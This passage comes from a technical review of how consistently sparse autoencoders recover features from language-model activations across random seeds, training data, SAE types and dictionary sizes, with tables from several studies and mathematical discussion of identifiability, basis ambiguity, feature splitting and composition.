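Gerasimov and colleagues followed this effect furthest, training SAEs on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents, which hardly ever recur across runs, dropped early and then levelled off near 8%. The share of stable latents kept rising, though more and more slowly, so extra training shrank the group that recurs in some runs but not others. An auditor with more compute could make a dictionary more reproducible by training longer, but could not expect to remove all the unstable latents.

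As in Liu's arithmetic model, a dictionary can still be changing with little sign of it in the reconstruction error. Ghosh and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. Under Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule, 2% of latents matched the reference at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

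Reconstruction had almost stopped improving well before that. Ghosh and colleagues measured it by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and checking how well the model still predicted the next token. On their scale, 1 means the replacement does no harm and 0 means it is as bad as setting the activations to zero. Averaged over several BatchTopK settings, the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored only 0.007 below the reference. Those trained on 25 million scored 0.002 below it, and doubling the data to 50 million brought no visible gain.

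The pattern was similar on two other base models. As the data increased from 5 to 50 million tokens, the share of matching latents rose from 1% to 18% on Qwen3-8B and from 2% to 15% on Pythia-160M. With more data, scores on other tests of SAE quality, such as how well automatic explanations predict a latent's activity, rose in some settings and fell in others.

The SAEs probably shared their starting weights, so these percentages show the effect of more data and don't measure agreement between seeds.

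### What the unstable latents contribute

Some latents that fail to recur clearly represent something, so retraining can lose more than noise. Paulo and Belrose describe one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865, well above the average of 0.72. Its partner in the second SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on short strings of characters inside longer words. Another latent fired on definite articles and other common words in legal and formal writing. Its explanation scored 0.91, but its similarity to its partner was 0.27.

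These examples are not typical, because Paulo and Belrose chose them for their high scores. Latents that appeared in more of the nine SAEs had better explanations on average, but a substantial share of those that appeared in only one also scored well. Any single SAE therefore probably misses some features that a person would recognise and another seed would have found.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that many unstable latents respond to spelling. Among latents with reasonably accurate explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of explanations for unstable latents and 32% of those for stable ones. A typical unstable latent fired on words starting with "Tor", while a typical stable one fired on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. After seeing 100 labelled examples, GPT-5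 classified another 100 latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their explanations alone.

To test how much stable and unstable latents matter to the model, Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen latents of each kind from the SAE's reconstruction. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44%. To make the comparison fair, they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. They then measured the altered reconstruction's explained variance and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when using it.

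Removing unstable latents barely changed explained variance, and removing even a large number of them made prediction only modestly worse. Removing far fewer stable latents did much more damage. The latents that recur across seeds therefore hold most of what the SAE captures about GPT-2's ordinary behaviour.

This is reassuring for someone who wants a general account of the model, but less so for an auditor looking for one particular behaviour, because the test averages over ordinary web text. A latent that mattered only when the model was about to deceive someone would hardly affect that average, so any given unstable latent could still be important.

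### Are ReLU or TopK SAEs more stable?

In an earlier study, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small from two seeds and found that they learned similar features. But when they trained SAEs only to preserve the model's final output, without requiring them to reconstruct its activations, the two seeds produced quite different features.

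Paulo and Belrose suspected that their own results were so much worse partly because of the type of SAE, so they trained several types on GPT-2. ReLU SAEs overlapped more between seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. So did gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.

Gerasimov and colleagues found the same ordering at layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents in every SAE:

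| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |

The ReLU SAEs were more stable than the TopK SAEs but less accurate at similar sparsity. With about 60 latents active per token, the ReLU SAE explained 83% of the variance and the TopK SAE 89%. The ReLU SAE with 91 active latents came close to the accuracy of the TopK SAE with only 32, and was still more stable.

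Song and colleagues found the opposite. On Pythia-160M, their TopK SAEs had a PW-MCC of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for gated, 0.49 for JumpReLU and 0.47 for ReLU. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, TopK was again highest at 0.79 and ReLU lowest at 0.57. Small differences in the layer or the matching rule can't explain a conflict this large.

Dead latents, which have stopped firing, are the most likely explanation, although neither group tested it. Song and colleagues report many dead latents in their ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on Pythia and few in the TopK and gated ones. A latent that dies early has little time to move from its random starting direction, so it should match latents from another seed little better than chance. PW-MCC averages over all latents, including dead ones. In Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs, the most common similarity between matched latents was close to zero.

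For dead latents to explain the ReLU SAEs' average of 0.47, nearly half of the dictionary would have to be dead. This rough estimate assumes that the live latents agreed as well as those in the TopK SAEs, at 0.82, and that dead ones matched at about 0.1. ReLU SAEs can lose close to that many latents. In one of the SAEs that Braun and colleagues trained on GPT-2, only about 26,000 of the 46,080 latents fired at least once in 500,000 tokens.

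The ReLU SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues seem to have avoided the problem. Their stability score also covers every latent in the dictionary, and a dead latent stuck near a random direction would almost always count as unstable. Only 0.3% of their ReLU latents were unstable, so very few can have been dead in this way. This is probably because their training loss included a term to revive latents that had been inactive for more than 20 batches.

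The choice of settings may also have affected the result. Song and colleagues tried six sparsity settings for each of these types and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC. For TopK, this was the smallest k they tried, and for ReLU it was the strongest sparsity penalty. Both settings were at the edge of the range tested, so either type might have scored higher outside it. Song and colleagues also didn't match the two types on the number of active latents, and sparser SAEs tend to be more stable.

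Dead latents may not be the whole explanation. If they were, one might expect Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs to have scored best with a weaker penalty than they did, because a stronger penalty usually kills more latents. In Braun and colleagues' SAEs, raising the penalty by half cut the number of latents still firing from 26,000 to 21,000. Perhaps the benefit of greater sparsity outweighed the loss of latents. Comparing only the latents that still fire, in SAEs of equal sparsity, would help to settle this.

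Ghosh and colleagues also found that ReLU SAEs matched their reference more often than BatchTopK SAEs did, on all three base models and with every amount of data. With 50 million tokens on Gemma-2-2B, the match rates were 47% for ReLU and 29% for BatchTopK. This is weaker evidence, because the runs probably shared their starting weights and may have differed greatly in sparsity. With the weakest sparsity penalty, a ReLU SAE for Gemma with 16,384 latents had about 1,290 active per token, while the BatchTopK SAEs had targets of 80 or 160.

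ReLU SAEs are probably more stable than TopK SAEs if training keeps their latents alive, but stability doesn't depend on the activation function alone. Song and colleagues' JumpReLU SAEs scored 0.49 on Pythia and 0.74 on Gemma, a larger difference than many of those between SAE types. An auditor would do better to measure an SAE's stability directly than to infer it from the type.

### Frequent and rare latents

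Despite these disputes, the three studies that compared seeds agree that the most frequently active latents usually recur and that the rarest often do not. Song and colleagues give the clearest figures, for two of their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M:

| Times active per million tokens | Number of latents | Average cosine with match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
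| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Agreement also rose with frequency in the ReLU, gated and JumpReLU SAEs. But frequency only roughly predicts how well a single latent matches. In the rarest group, the similarities had a standard deviation of 0.28, so some latents matched very well and others hardly at all.

Paulo and Belrose also found that the latents that fired most often had a counterpart in all eight other SAEs, and those that fired least often had none. Between these extremes, the relationship partly reversed, and many latents without a match fired more often than the typical latent found in every SAE. The averages from Gerasimov and colleagues also show that unstable latents need not be rare. Their average rate of 0.18% of tokens is 1,800 firings per million, although a few very active latents may have raised it.

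Song and colleagues' experiments with artificial data suggest that frequency matters in its own right, not just because it goes along with some other property that makes a feature easy to learn. They created 800 features in ten equal groups, made some groups much more common than others, and trained SAEs with only 80 latents. A group that appeared twice as often as another received about two and a half times as many latents, and the SAEs recovered the more common group's features more accurately.

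In a larger simulation with 400,000 features, there was little link between a feature's frequency and whether it recurred across training seeds when the SAEs had only 80 or 160 latents. With 10,000 latents, the link was strong across a wide range of frequencies, because the SAEs had enough room to learn moderately common features consistently but not the rarest ones.

The features an auditor cares about most may well be rare. A "deception" latent that fired only a few times per million tokens of ordinary text would fall in one of the two lowest groups in the table, where the average matches are 0.51 and 0.74.

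## Why do equally good dictionaries disagree?

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can reconstruct them about equally well and still differ in many of their latents. This could be because one best dictionary exists and training often fails to find it, or because many dictionaries fit the data equally well and the seed determines which one training finds. A better training method could fix the first problem, but the second only by adding a new criterion for choosing among the dictionaries.

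### Training can stop in many places

Training changes an SAE's weights in small steps that lower the loss, until no small step lowers it further. If a loss is convex, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a single bowl, every such stopping point is a best solution. The SAE loss is not convex. Reordering a trained SAE's latents gives a second SAE with the same loss. If the loss were convex, averaging the two SAEs' weights would give an SAE at least as good as either, but the averaging would blend unrelated directions and ruin the reconstruction.

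Two runs can learn the same features in a different order, but this doesn't affect the comparison because matching ignores order. A non-convex loss can also have multiple local optima, which are stopping points that can differ in the features themselves, and the random starting weights determine which one a run reaches.

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) rewrote the problem that a ReLU SAE solves in terms of how similar the latents' activity is on each pair of activations. In that form, only the limit on the number of latents makes the problem non-convex. The limit stops mattering once there are N(N+1)/2 latents for N activations, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ latents for a billion activations. A dictionary approaching that size would be useless for interpretation, because it would assign a separate latent to each distinct direction in the data.

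Choosing latents is hard even when the dictionary is fixed. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that finding the best k latents for a given activation is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. An SAE's encoder instead uses one matrix multiplication and a cutoff, which is fast but only approximates the best choice.

TopK SAEs can also disagree because they keep only the k strongest latents on each token. Suppose k is 1 and two latents match an activation with strengths of 2.00 and 1.99. The SAE keeps the first and sets the second to zero. A tiny change in the weights can reverse their order, and the reconstruction then jumps from one direction to the other. Training on the reconstruction loss also updates only the latents kept on that token, so a small advantage from the random initial weights can grow.

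Gerasimov and colleagues suspect that this hard limit is the main source of seed dependence in TopK SAEs. In their GPT-2 comparison, BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the limit to a whole batch, had almost exactly the same shares of stable and unstable features as TopK SAEs. Their ReLU SAEs, which have no hard limit, were more stable, which also fits this explanation. But the ReLU SAEs were less accurate too, so their stability doesn't prove it.

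Training that starts at the true features may also move away from them. Dorrell derived a condition that a set of features must meet to be a local optimum. Two features that vary independently and are often absent meet it, whatever the angle between them. Two features that point in similar directions and are never both absent can fail it, because merging them lowers the loss. Dorrell trained two-latent dictionaries on artificial data of each kind, and the dictionaries kept the original features only when the condition held.

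### When the data allow only one dictionary

In a separate line of work, mathematicians study whether the data determine the dictionary, regardless of the method used to search for it. A dictionary that the data determine is called identifiable.

The main requirement is that no two different combinations of latents produce the same activation. For a dictionary A and any two vectors f and f′ with at most k non-zero entries, this means

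A f = A f′ implies f = f′

This is the spark condition. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set, meaning a set of directions that have a weighted sum of zero with at least one nonzero weight. If two different combinations of k latents give the same activation, subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of zero over at most 2k directions. The condition therefore holds exactly when spark(A) > 2k.

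Random directions meet this requirement easily. In 768 dimensions, any 768 of them are almost certainly linearly independent, so the spark is 769, while an SAE with k = 64 needs a spark of only 129. But learned directions are not random, and Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* that computing the spark of a given dictionary is NP-hard.

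Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the spark condition is enough for uniqueness if there are enough suitable data. Suppose every data point is an exact sum of at most k directions from a dictionary A that meets the condition. Then any dictionary B of the same size that also rebuilds every point exactly, with at most k latents each, must satisfy

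A = B P D

where P changes the order of the directions and D rescales each one, possibly flipping its sign. In other words, B is the same dictionary apart from order and scale.

The case k = 2 shows where the uniqueness comes from. Data points that mix features 1 and 2 fill out one plane, and points that mix features 1 and 3 fill out another. The planes meet in a single line, the direction of feature 1. With enough points, any other dictionary that uses two latents per point has to reproduce both planes, so it needs a latent along that line. Feature 1 is identifiable because it occurs with different features in different points. If features 1 and 2 always occurred together, the data would determine their plane but not the two directions within it.

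Song and colleagues adapted the theorem to TopK SAEs. They replaced the spark condition, which is hard to check, with a round-trip condition. It requires that decoding any set of k latent values into an activation, then encoding that activation, recovers the original values. This guarantees the spark condition because the encoder gives only one output for each activation, so two different sets of latent values, f and f′, can't decode to the same activation.

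Two TopK SAEs of the same size that meet all the conditions must learn the same dictionary up to order and scale, even with far more latents than dimensions. On real language models, the conditions fare as follows:

| Condition | Status on real activations |
|---|---|
| At most k latents active on each token | True of TopK SAEs by design, but not of the other types |
| Reconstruction error near zero | Measurable, and usually not met: the main GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues left 11% of the variance unexplained |
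| Values survive the round trip | Can be checked on samples, but not on every possible combination |
| Data cover enough combinations of features | Cannot be checked, because nobody knows the true features |

The last condition is hard to meet. One version of Hillar and Sommer's result requires k + 1 random samples for every possible set of k latents. With 16,384 latents and 64 active, there are about 10¹⁸⁰ such sets, while SAEs train on perhaps 10⁹ or 10¹⁰ tokens. That many samples is sufficient but may not be necessary, so real dictionaries could be unique with much less data, though the theorem can't prove that they are. Song and colleagues therefore treat high agreement on real activations as evidence of approximate consistency, not as a guarantee.

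Nelson and colleagues give less demanding requirements under which dictionaries approximately agree. Reconstruction must be good, the data must be dense enough, latents that fire together must point in sufficiently different directions, and no two latents can always fire together. The third requirement can be measured on a trained SAE because it covers only combinations of latents that actually occur.

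They also prove that, for a dictionary they construct, any continuous encoder can be swapped for another that is just as accurate but makes different latents fire on some inputs. So two SAEs could share decoder directions and still differ in when their latents fire. The proof doesn't directly cover TopK encoders, which are not continuous.

### Would more data bring the runs together?

Ghosh and colleagues proved that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data will converge to the same encoder and decoder directions as one trained on all of it, as the total amount of data grows. The proof depends on four assumptions:

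- Both runs use the same type of SAE and the same loss, and their data come from the same distribution.
- With enough data, the loss measured on each sample approaches the loss on the whole distribution.
- With enough data, training gets close to the best solution for its sample.
- All the best solutions for the whole distribution contain the same features, apart from their order, and are clearly separated from any alternative.

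The first two assumptions give both runs the same target, and random sampling can satisfy them. The third brings both runs close to that target, but it may fail because of local optima. The fourth ensures that the target is a single dictionary, which is the point in dispute. An auditor therefore can't conclude from the theorem that enough data will make two real dictionaries agree.

Training can also fail to find the true dictionary when the data allow only one answer. Song and colleagues made artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three features active at a time. Random directions in 8 dimensions have a spark of 9, which is above the required 6, and the 50,000 data points easily covered the 560 possible combinations. TopK SAEs with 16 latents recovered the true dictionary with an average similarity of 0.97, while ReLU SAEs reached 0.72 before falling to 0.63. Ambiguity in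 the data can't explain the ReLU SAEs' failure, so the cause must lie in their design, loss or training. One handicap was that some of the artificial features had negative strengths, which a ReLU latent can't represent.

### Too many latents, too few, and rare concepts

That experiment gave the SAE exactly as many latents as there were features. Nobody knows the right number for a language model, so Song and colleagues also tried dictionaries that were too large and too small, with eight features active at a time:

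| True features | Latents | Similarity to the true dictionary | Agreement between runs (PW-MCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

When a dictionary has too many latents, different runs learn different near-copies of the same features. Song and colleagues saw these copies when they ranked the latents by similarity to the true features, because the scores stayed high well past the 80th latent.

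With too few latents, both scores fell, because one latent can't represent ten features at once. The 0.75 also flatters the SAEs. Song and colleagues repeated this setting with 20-dimensional activations and got 0.74 and 0.62. In so few dimensions, 80 random directions would already score about two-thirds against 800 true ones. (The two rows of the table differ in the number of true features as well as the number of latents, so they illustrate two problems and don't measure which is worse.)

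Both problems can occur within one dictionary, because common concepts receive more than their share of latents. In Song and colleagues' experiment with ten groups of features, the most common group appeared ten times as often as the rarest. The formula they fitted to the results predicts that the most common group would get about 36 of the 80 latents and the rarest fewer than two. In a larger dictionary, the common groups could have more latents than features while the rare groups still had too few. An auditor who enlarges the dictionary to find a rare "deception" feature may therefore also get more duplicates of common ones.

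A poor choice of k has similar effects. With 40 features, 40 latents and eight features active at a time, recovery was best when k was also eight. It fell steeply for smaller k, because the SAE had to merge or ignore some features, and more gently for larger k, which left room for near-duplicates. This may be why TopK SAEs on real models often agree less as k rises.

Agreement between runs can also improve without the SAEs getting closer to the true dictionary. When Song and colleagues divided the 800 features into 100 equally common groups and let only features from the same group occur together, agreement rose from 0.62 to 0.67, but similarity to the true dictionary stayed at about 0.74.

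### Several features in one plane

Runs can also disagree because several features share a space with few dimensions. Suppose a model has six features whose directions all lie in one plane, at 30°, 90°, 150°, 210°, 270° and 330°, and that only one is active at a time, always with strength 1. An SAE from one seed has three latents in this plane, at 0°, 120° and 240°. An SAE from another seed has three at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each can rebuild every feature exactly:

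| True feature | First SAE | Second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.15 × (0°) + 0.58 × (120°) | 1.15 × (60°) + 0.58 × (300°) |
| 90° | 1.15 × (120°) + 0.58 × (0°) | 1.15 × (60°) + 0.58 × (180°) |
| 150° | 1.15 × (120°) + 0.58 × (240°) | 1.15 × (180°) + 0.58 × (60°) |

The other three features follow the same pattern. Both SAEs have zero error, use two latents per feature and have the same total activity, so they have the same loss under either ReLU or TopK training. Yet every latent in the first SAE is 60° from its nearest counterpart in the second, a cosine of 0.5, so a matching test with the usual threshold of 0.7 would find no shared features. Neither dictionary contains any of the six true directions.

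The two SAEs represent the same plane with different sets of directions, or bases, which Gerasimov and colleagues call basis ambiguity. The spark condition rules this out because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. A dictionary that contains them therefore has a spark of at most 3, which is too small for any k above 1.

An SAE with six latents available for this plane could do better by giving each feature its own latent, since it would then need only one active latent per token instead of two. But SAEs give few latents to rare features. In a TopK SAE, using two latents also has no downside unless the second slot is needed for something else. And if several of the six features were active together, two latents could represent them all, which would reduce the advantage of separate latents.

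### Where the unstable latents lie

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for signs of basis ambiguity in their 96 GPT-2 SAEs. They first estimated how many of the 768 dimensions the unstable latents' directions effectively fill, and did the same for an equal number of stable latents. The unstable latents filled 59 to 65% of the dimensions and the stable ones 80 to 81%. The unstable latents are therefore more concentrated, but they still fill about 450 to 500 dimensions, far more than the two of a plane.

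They then compared this region of activation space across seeds and found that it recurs even though the individual latents in it do not. The main dimensions of the unstable latents in one SAE accounted for those in other SAEs nearly as well as for its own. A simple classifier also learned to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions alone. For latents that never reappeared in another run, it scored about 0.73 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It did almost as well on dictionaries from other seeds.

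To check that shared dimensions could cause instability, they built artificial data with 32 dimensions and 100 features. Eighty of the features pointed in unrestricted directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, and those features reappeared in nearly every run. The latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The features outside the plane remained recoverable even though the dictionary as a whole violated the spark condition.

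However, rotation within the plane can't fully explain the 25%. If four latents are spread evenly around a plane, every direction in the plane is within 45° of one of them, which is close enough to count as a match. If each SAE had spread its 20 latents around the plane, nearly all of them would have matched. Many of the latents probably pointed partly out of the plane or bunched together within it. Still, different runs learned subspaces for these features that were more alike than expected by chance, so the runs did share some structure.

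Gerasimov and colleagues also recovered part of what the SAEs had missed. They selected data points on which exactly one unstable latent was active, added the reconstruction error back to that latent's contribution, and clustered the results. The cluster centres were closer to the true directions than the latents were. So in this artificial case, the data contained evidence of individual features that the SAEs had failed to separate. The method requires knowing the number of true features in advance, and putting the recovered directions into the SAE did not improve its explained variance.

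Li's results on vision encoders are compatible with basis ambiguity. When a latent had no good match in a second SAE, a weighted combination of that SAE's latents almost never reproduced its contribution. The same method would also fail in the six-feature example, where both SAEs rebuild the whole activation perfectly. If the features are equally common, the best weighted combination of the first SAE's latents reproduces a latent from the second with an error of 0.6, well above Li's limit of 0.25. The two SAEs divide the activation between their latents differently on each input, and fixed weights can't undo that. Li's test can therefore show that a latent doesn't correspond to a fixed mixture of the other SAE's latents, but the two dictionaries may still cover the same space.

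Gerasimov and colleagues show that basis ambiguity can produce unstable latents and that real unstable latents have some of the expected geometry. They don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts whose values vary gradually or in a cycle, such as temperatures, colours and days of the week. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for such a concept lie along a curve or surface, which they call a manifold. The days of the week form a loop. These shapes affect the model's behaviour. When the researchers moved an activation step by step from the centre of the "Wednesday" activations to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the model's output probabilities changed smoothly.

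An SAE can represent such a shape in two ways. A small group of latents can span the whole space that contains it, with every latent available for every value, or each latent can cover one stretch of the shape. Bhalla and colleagues argue that both leave room for disagreement between seeds, because many sets of directions span the same space and there are many ways to divide the same curve into stretches. For example, if a model represents the time of day as a circle, one SAE might have latents centred on midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m., while another has latents centred on 3 a.m., 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m., which cover the circle equally well.

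Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama activations, with several dictionary sizes and sparsity settings. All of them needed many more latents to reconstruct a shape than the shape had dimensions, and the latents overlapped. For calendar years, some latents responded to the final digit, and so fired on one year in ten, while others carried information about the decade. For days of the week, latents tended to specialise in particular days. Different seeds might well agree on these latents, because the days are natural places to divide the loop.

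The main experiments varied the type, size and sparsity of the SAE but not its seed. They show that SAEs break continuous concepts into pieces, but they don't test the argument that different seeds produce different pieces. Nelson and colleagues also treat SAEs as approximating curved shapes with flat patches, but they conclude that independent runs should find nearly the same patches if four requirements hold. Comparing how SAEs trained with different seeds divide a concept such as years would test the two views directly.

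If Bhalla and colleagues are right, comparing latents one by one would miss much of what two dictionaries share. They tried to group latents by concept, using colours, days and temperature as test cases. Grouping by which latents fired together separated the three concepts, but grouping by similarity between decoder directions did not, because latents covering different parts of a curve can point in quite different directions.

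### Is there one right decomposition?

These results support two explanations for the disagreement between seeds. The model may have a definite set of features, some of which SAEs fail to identify. Or there may be no single correct list of directions, and an SAE is one of several workable descriptions.

Song and colleagues lean towards the first reading, at least as a working assumption. They argue that good choices of SAE type and training can make dictionaries highly consistent, so researchers shouldn't accept instability as unavoidable. The experiments on artificial data partly support them. TopK SAEs found nearly the whole true dictionary when its size and sparsity were known, and the clustering test of Gerasimov and colleagues recovered directions that the SAEs had missed. Dorrell also cites a proof by Tang and colleagues (2025) that, for sufficiently sparse features, only the true features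 minimise an approximate version of the loss. But all of these results assume that a true dictionary exists, so although they show that SAEs can find one under good conditions, they don't show that a language model has one.

The many latents that recur in almost every GPT-2 run are better evidence, because they come from a real model and mostly disappear when the model's weights are random. But the loss could still produce some of this agreement. Dorrell showed that the dictionary that minimizes a ReLU SAE's loss never contains a latent that fires only when another does. If a model has nested features of that kind, every seed will tend to misrepresent them in the same way.

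Paulo and Belrose favour the second reading and regard an SAE's features as a useful decomposition rather than a universal list. The planes and curves support this view most directly, because the choice of directions there can be arbitrary even when the reconstruction is perfect. Some latents were still unstable after 10 billion training tokens, which is also consistent with this view, though a persistent local optimum would look the same. Song and colleagues acknowledge research in which several incompatible explanations fit the same model behaviour, but they argue that even a merely useful decomposition is more valuable to science if its parts are stable.

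The two readings may each be right about different features. A common feature that appears alongside many different features and has its own direction meets the conditions for recovery, and SAEs do tend to find common features repeatedly. When a concept is spread over a plane or a curve, the space it occupies may be well defined even though the individual latents are not. If "deception" is such a concept, two auditors could find latents for it that don't match, even though their dictionaries represent the same underlying structure.

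## What happens to features when the dictionary is made larger?

An auditor who can't find a "deception" latent in a small dictionary might train a larger one. The larger dictionary will probably contain concepts that the small one lacked, but it may be missing some of the small one's latents.

Bricken and colleagues first reported feature splitting, in which several latents in a larger dictionary cover what one latent covered in a smaller one, in their 2023 study of a one-layer language model. Their dictionary of 512 latents had a single latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, three latents covered the same text. One fired mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and one on base64 strings that encoded ordinary text. A dictionary of 16,384 latents had many more for base64. Bricken and colleagues suggested that dictionary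 size therefore mattered less than it might seem, because a small dictionary could summarize a larger one.

A smaller dictionary can miss some features entirely and represent others more coarsely. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found that a larger SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller SAE did not represent. Leask and colleagues then systematically compared dictionaries of different sizes. They found that a larger dictionary contains finer versions of the smaller one's latents, new latents for information that the smaller one missed, and latents that combine several of the smaller one's.

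### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching to tell new latents from finer versions of old ones. The method adds the contribution of one latent from a large SAE to a small SAE's reconstruction and checks whether the error falls. If the error falls, the latent supplies something the small SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the small SAE already represented that information and the stitched version counts it twice, so they call it a reconstruction latent. For example, if an activation contains a "German" direction at strength 2 and the small SAE already rebuilds it correctly, adding a second "German" latent raises the total to 4.

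Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the study used a simpler test on its two smallest GPT-2 SAEs, which have 768 and 1,536 latents. Adding a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one tended to reduce the error if its highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, and to increase the error otherwise. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 (43%) fell below this threshold and were classed as novel. Adding all of them to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%, a little over half of the difference in error between the two SAEs.

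One novel latent fired on the phrase "make sure". Its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent fired, error was higher than on other inputs by 0.29 for the larger SAE and 0.59 for the smaller one. The average over all 657 latents showed a similar pattern, so the smaller SAE did particularly badly on the inputs these latents cover.

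Ordinary variation between training runs can't explain a share as large as 43%. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of equal size, only 6% of latents had no match above 0.7.

The threshold doesn't transfer between models. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, the cosine that best separated helpful additions from harmful ones was about 0.4. Applying the GPT-2 threshold to these SAEs would have labelled many duplicates as novel.

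Reconstruction latents have to replace old latents rather than be added alongside them. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents with a cosine similarity above the threshold and swapped each linked group as a unit, for instance replacing one broad latent with its three finer versions. They moved step by step from the 768-latent SAE to the 12,288-latent one by adding the novel latents and then swapping the groups. Swaps almost always reduced the number of latents active per token. They also reduced the reconstruction error on average, although a typical swap increased it. Much of the benefit of the finer versions therefore comes from greater sparsity rather than new information.

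### Blue squares and Albert Einstein

Some latents in a larger SAE closely matched several latents in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this as composition, in which a single latent represents a combination of concepts. Splitting alone would not produce these matches, since it turns one latent into several.

Their illustration is a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A larger SAE can learn nine, one for each pair. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, so that the activation for a blue square is their sum, with length √2, or about 1.41:

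| | Six separate latents | Nine combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active on a blue square | "blue" and "square" | "blue square" |
| Their values | 1 and 1 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| L1 penalty | 2λ | 1.41λ |

Both dictionaries are perfectly accurate, but the combined one has a lower penalty, so a ReLU SAE with enough latents can reduce its loss by learning the combinations. A TopK SAE limited to one active latent benefits even more, because with separate latents it could rebuild only the colour or the shape. But covering 100 colours and 100 shapes takes 10,000 combined latents, compared with 200 separate ones, so composition is mainly a problem for large dictionaries.

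The nine-latent dictionary has no latent for "blue". Someone looking for one would have to notice that three latents have blue in common. Similarly, a large dictionary might have latents for deception about money and deception about code, but none for deception in general.

Some of the 657 latents counted as novel may also be combinations of existing ones. The "blue square" latent has a cosine of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square", just enough to count as a reconstruction latent. A latent that combined three equally strong perpendicular parts would have a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even if it contained nothing new.

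To find out what the latents in large dictionaries are made of, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE learned to reconstruct each direction from a dictionary of 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, using four on average. The latent for Albert Einstein contained scientist, German and famous-person meta-latents, as well as ones for space and astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

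The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the 49,152 directions. Picking the best four from 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5%, so the latents share a good deal of structure. Explanations of a latent's parts were also informative enough for GPT-4o-mini to pick the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Many meta-latents closely resembled latents in an ordinary SAE of similar size, which suggests that the large dictionary's latents are partly combinations of latents from a smaller dictionary.

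This is good evidence that many latents are not atomic, but it doesn't show that the meta-latents are atomic. A meta-SAE with a different size or sparsity setting could split the latents into different parts. The meta-SAE also leaves 45% of the variance unexplained, some of which may be specific to Einstein. The model may well use "Einstein" as a single unit, for example to recall facts about Einstein that don't follow from his being a famous German scientist.

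Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, accepts that an "Einstein" latent may be worth having, but tries to make latents less decomposable in general. Levinson trained a meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and penalised the main SAE for any decoder direction that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. On GPT-2 large, this reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5%. Separate latents for "too hot" and "me too" replaced a single latent for the word "too". Scores for automatic explanations rose from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 51.6% of matched latents improved. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. A penalty about three times as strong raised the correlations above their level with no penalty, so there is a limit to how much this method can reduce composition.

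### Does splitting ever stop?

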